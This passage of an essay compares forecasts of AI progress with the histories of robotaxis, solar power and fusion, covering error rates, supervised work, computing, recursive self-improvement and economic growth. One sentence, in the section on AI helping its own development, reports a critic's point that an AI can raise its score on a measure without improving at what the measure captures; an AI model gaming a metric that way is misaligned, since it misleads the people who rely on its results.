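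That rule has a serious problem, because people cite it mainly for technologies that eventually arrived. Novella's own list of technologies that disappointed people includes flying cars and the hydrogen economy. People were right to give up on the Hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through tubes at very high speed. Brooks notes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that every company formed to commercialize it has now closed.

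AI's progress in 2026 is also an imperfect example of disappointment leading people to underestimate a technology. The superforecasters who underestimated AI in 2022 had not been enthusiasts who gave up after a missed date. Their record is a good reason to avoid underestimating AI, but it doesn't show that disappointment caused their error.

### Where AI differs from driving

| Feature | Driving | AI that works on a computer |
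|---|---|---|
| Cost of a rare error | Often injury or death | Usually small, occasionally enormous |
| Checking and retrying | Rarely possible in traffic | Often possible, but hard for open-ended work |
| Value when it still needs supervision | Small, because the driver has to stay | Large, because checking can be quicker than doing |
| Computing | Must fit in the car and react at once | Can use a data centre for hours |
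| Expansion | Needs more cars and local permission | Needs more computing power, but no new product for each user |
| Help with its own development | Mostly data | Data, programming and research |

Every difference in the table is a reason to expect AI to spread faster than robotaxis did, but some of the differences are smaller than they look, and they matter more for some kinds of work than for others.

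#### Errors and checking

Driving requires unusually high reliability because human drivers rarely crash, and robotaxi companies have to match that very low error rate. They also face much closer scrutiny than human drivers. Defant (2026) writes in *Driverless Cars and Human Error* that people treat fatal human mistakes as tragic but familiar, while they judge the whole technology by each robotaxi mistake.

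Christiano argued that most jobs are different from driving, where most minutes are easy even for people and avoiding mistakes in the rare dangerous ones matters most. A software engineer can write tests, think carefully and correct errors before anyone uses the program. He thought that people who expected reliability to delay AI everywhere were relying too heavily on one example. But he accepted that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was larger than it looked from outside, and he expected the same throughout machine learning.

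An AI that can check its work and try again can be much more reliable, but a car can't undo a left turn. Suppose an AI gets a programming task right 90% of the time, and tries again whenever its work fails a set of tests. The tests catch 95% of its failures and never reject correct work. Of every 1,000 first attempts, 900 are right and pass, 95 are wrong and fail, and 5 are wrong but pass. About one in 181 accepted programs is faulty, compared with one in ten without the tests. This is an 18-fold improvement, whereas Karpathy recalls that each tenfold improvement at Tesla took around two years.

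The strongest reply is that AI agents can run at a scale where rare mistakes become frequent. Patel and Karpathy discussed a coding agent that goes seven years without a serious mistake, roughly as they supposed a human driver does. Seven years of full-time work is about 14,000 hours, and 10,000 copies of an agent working around the clock would do that much in 84 minutes. An error rate that seems excellent for one worker would then produce about 17 serious mistakes a day.

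People doing the same amount of work with the same error rate would cause just as many disasters, so this number alone is no reason to prefer them. The greater danger is that copies of one AI share the same weaknesses and may all fail together, much as Waymo's cars blocked junctions across San Francisco during the 2025 power cut. Unfamiliar situations are a likely cause of such failures. Strange Cosmos quotes Drago Anguelov, a Waymo vice-president, saying in 2021 that handling cases with almost no examples was "still an open research problem" for machine learning. AI has improved greatly since then, but he was describing a problem for machine learning in general, not just for cars.

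Christiano's argument is therefore most convincing when somebody checks the AI's work before it can do harm. It is less convincing for agents that move money or change important systems by themselves, particularly if companies remove human checks to save time.

#### Supervised work

A system that still needs supervision is also more useful in an office than in a car. Novella asked what the point of a self-driving car was if he had to stay vigilant at the wheel. Suppose an office task takes a person ten hours, an AI gets it right 80% of the time, and checking the result takes an hour. Using the AI and redoing its failures by hand then takes three hours on average (1 + 0.2 × 10).

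AI companies can therefore earn money long before their products can work alone, and they can spend it on improvements. A robotaxi company saves nothing on wages until it can remove the driver. This difference helps explain why so many robotaxi projects ran out of money or were abandoned, and it makes a similar collapse less likely in AI.

#### Computers, cars and permits

A car's computer has to react in a fraction of a second and run on the car's battery. One reader of Christiano's 2023 review estimated that Tesla's computer used 36 watts. Over ten hours of driving, it would use 0.36 kilowatt-hours, or 0.65% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. Ten times the computing power on the same kind of chip would use 6.5%, and a hundred times would use 65%. Developers have improved language models by making them far larger, but carmakers can't do the same without better chips.

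An AI in a data centre can spend minutes or hours on a hard problem. Karpathy agreed that this was an important difference from driving, though he expected some limits on speed and size once companies had to serve huge numbers of office workers at once.

Robotaxis also take longer to roll out than AI models. Karpathy said that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". The first lesson in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is that cameras alone aren't enough, so Waymo has to equip every car with several kinds of sensor. It also needs permission to operate and has to prepare for each new city. An AI company can offer a new model to millions of customers on release day. It still needs chips and electricity to run the model, but it doesn't have to build a machine for each customer.

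Karpathy thought the social obstacles to self-driving cars would carry over to AI in the workplace. Protesters have stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on them, and he expected workplace AI to meet similar resistance, along with disputes over law and insurance.

#### Help with its own development

Waymo's cars collect data that engineers use to improve the software, but the cars can't write the next version. AI can already do much of the programming for its successor, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that this has sped up progress considerably. If the effect keeps growing, the history of self-driving cars will be a poor guide to AI, because nothing similar happened there.

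Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that it probably will. His reasoning has three steps:

1. AI improves fastest at work whose results a computer can measure.
2. AI research has many such measures, for example how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it learns a new video game.
3. Better learning methods tend to help with many tasks, so an AI that is good only at research could still produce AI that is good at nearly everything.

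Patel admits that the starting point is narrow, since GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He expects AI researchers to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

Cindy Wu, one of his critics, replied that choosing a good measure is most of the work, because an AI can raise its score without getting better at what the measure was meant to capture. Patel's answer is strongest for training data. He and a Princeton student compared public data collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in other subjects. So AI could plausibly do it too, but the comparison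 doesn't show that the same methods would teach a model to edit videos.

There is also evidence that AI cannot yet do research by itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. But an AI may not need to write a publishable paper to improve its successor if most gains come from many small experiments with measurable results.

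### From capability to effects

Even if AI's abilities grow much faster than those of self-driving cars did, its effects on society may not grow much faster. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to be transformative but think the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone finds a safe way to shorten them. They also mention people's resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Two of them set out an earlier form of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. It counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small.

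The history of robotaxis supports them only partly. Until about 2020, the main obstacle was that the cars weren't good enough. Since then permits, fleets and demand have mattered more, but capability still matters too. California slowed Waymo's service by barring its driverless cars from motorways, but it did so because the cars had made a mistake.

Rodney Brooks expects an even longer wait. In his August 2026 essay, he wrote that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, hardware takes longer, and a technology needs over 50 years of use at scale to reshape the economy. One of his examples is the Unix operating system, which Bell Labs began developing in 1969. A free version called Linux followed in 1991, and Microsoft adopted Linux only in 2012. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that thinking so was the "this time is different"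 mistake.

His periods look too long as a general rule. Electricity raised the productivity of American factories sooner, and Linux had to displace systems that already worked. AI has spread much faster by some measures, with OpenAI and Anthropic reaching a combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. But that is less than a thousandth of the world's output, so AI could still be slow to affect the whole economy.

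Karpathy doubts that AI will change the rate of economic growth. He told Patel that he had looked for computers and the iPhone in the figures for economic output and couldn't find them, because each spread gradually. He expects AI to help growth continue at about 2% a year. Patel replied that AI able to replace a worker would add to the labour force, as if billions of skilled people had joined the economy. He pointed out that growth had risen from about 0.2% to 2% with the Industrial Revolution, and that places such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen had grown by more than 10% a year for decades.

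At 2% growth an economy doubles in 35 years, and at 20%, the rate Patel imagines, it doubles in under four. Karpathy and Patel could therefore agree about when AI will match human experts and still disagree by decades about when it will be transformative, which depends on its economic effects. Driving is more useful for predicting the delay between a capability and its effects than for predicting when the capability will arrive.

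### Solar power, fusion and the choice of comparison

Driving is also only one technology. Someone who has no idea what share of promising technologies arrive late, and who considers every share from none to all equally likely, should give the next one a 50% chance of being late. Seeing one late arrival should raise that to 67%. Even this small increase assumes that the technology was chosen at random, but people often cite self-driving cars because they were late.

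Solar power grew faster than forecast, whereas self-driving cars arrived later than predicted. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts for 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, about 14 years early. Capacity had doubled about every two years, rather than roughly every six as the forecast implied.

Fusion has the opposite record. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that within two decades someone would find a method for releasing fusion energy in a controlled way. Laboratory experiments have since done this briefly, so on a generous reading his forecast came true late, but practical fusion power still doesn't exist. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, Brooks (2026) thinks it increasingly likely in the next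 ten to twenty years, which would make the wait at least four times Bhabha's two decades.

The next table shows a forecast that transformative AI is ten years away, corrected by the error in each of these cases. For driving, the error comes from comparing Sergey Brin's five-year forecast from 2012 with the time until Waymo opened its driverless service.

| Technology | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Ten years for AI would become |
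|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 21 years | 7 years | About 3 years |
| Self-driving cars | 5 years | 8 years | 16 years |
| Practical fusion power | 20 years | More than 71 years | More than 35 years |

The range would be just as wide with other choices. For instance, using Musk's forecasts instead of Brin's would make the correction for driving much larger. The three forecasts also describe different kinds of event. Solar panels already worked in 2009 and only had to become cheaper and more common, while nobody in 1955 knew how to build a fusion power station. The spread of today's coding agents is more like the spread of solar panels, and building an AI that can do every job is more like building a fusion power station.

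It may be better to choose comparisons by their features than by how famous their delays are. Novella's post gives two examples from genetics. A few severe side effects in the 1990s set gene therapy back by about two decades, while the Human Genome Project, which could repeat a faulty measurement without hurting a patient, finished two years early. The harm an error can do may therefore predict delays better than the field of research does, but two examples that one author happened to pick aren't enough to establish that.
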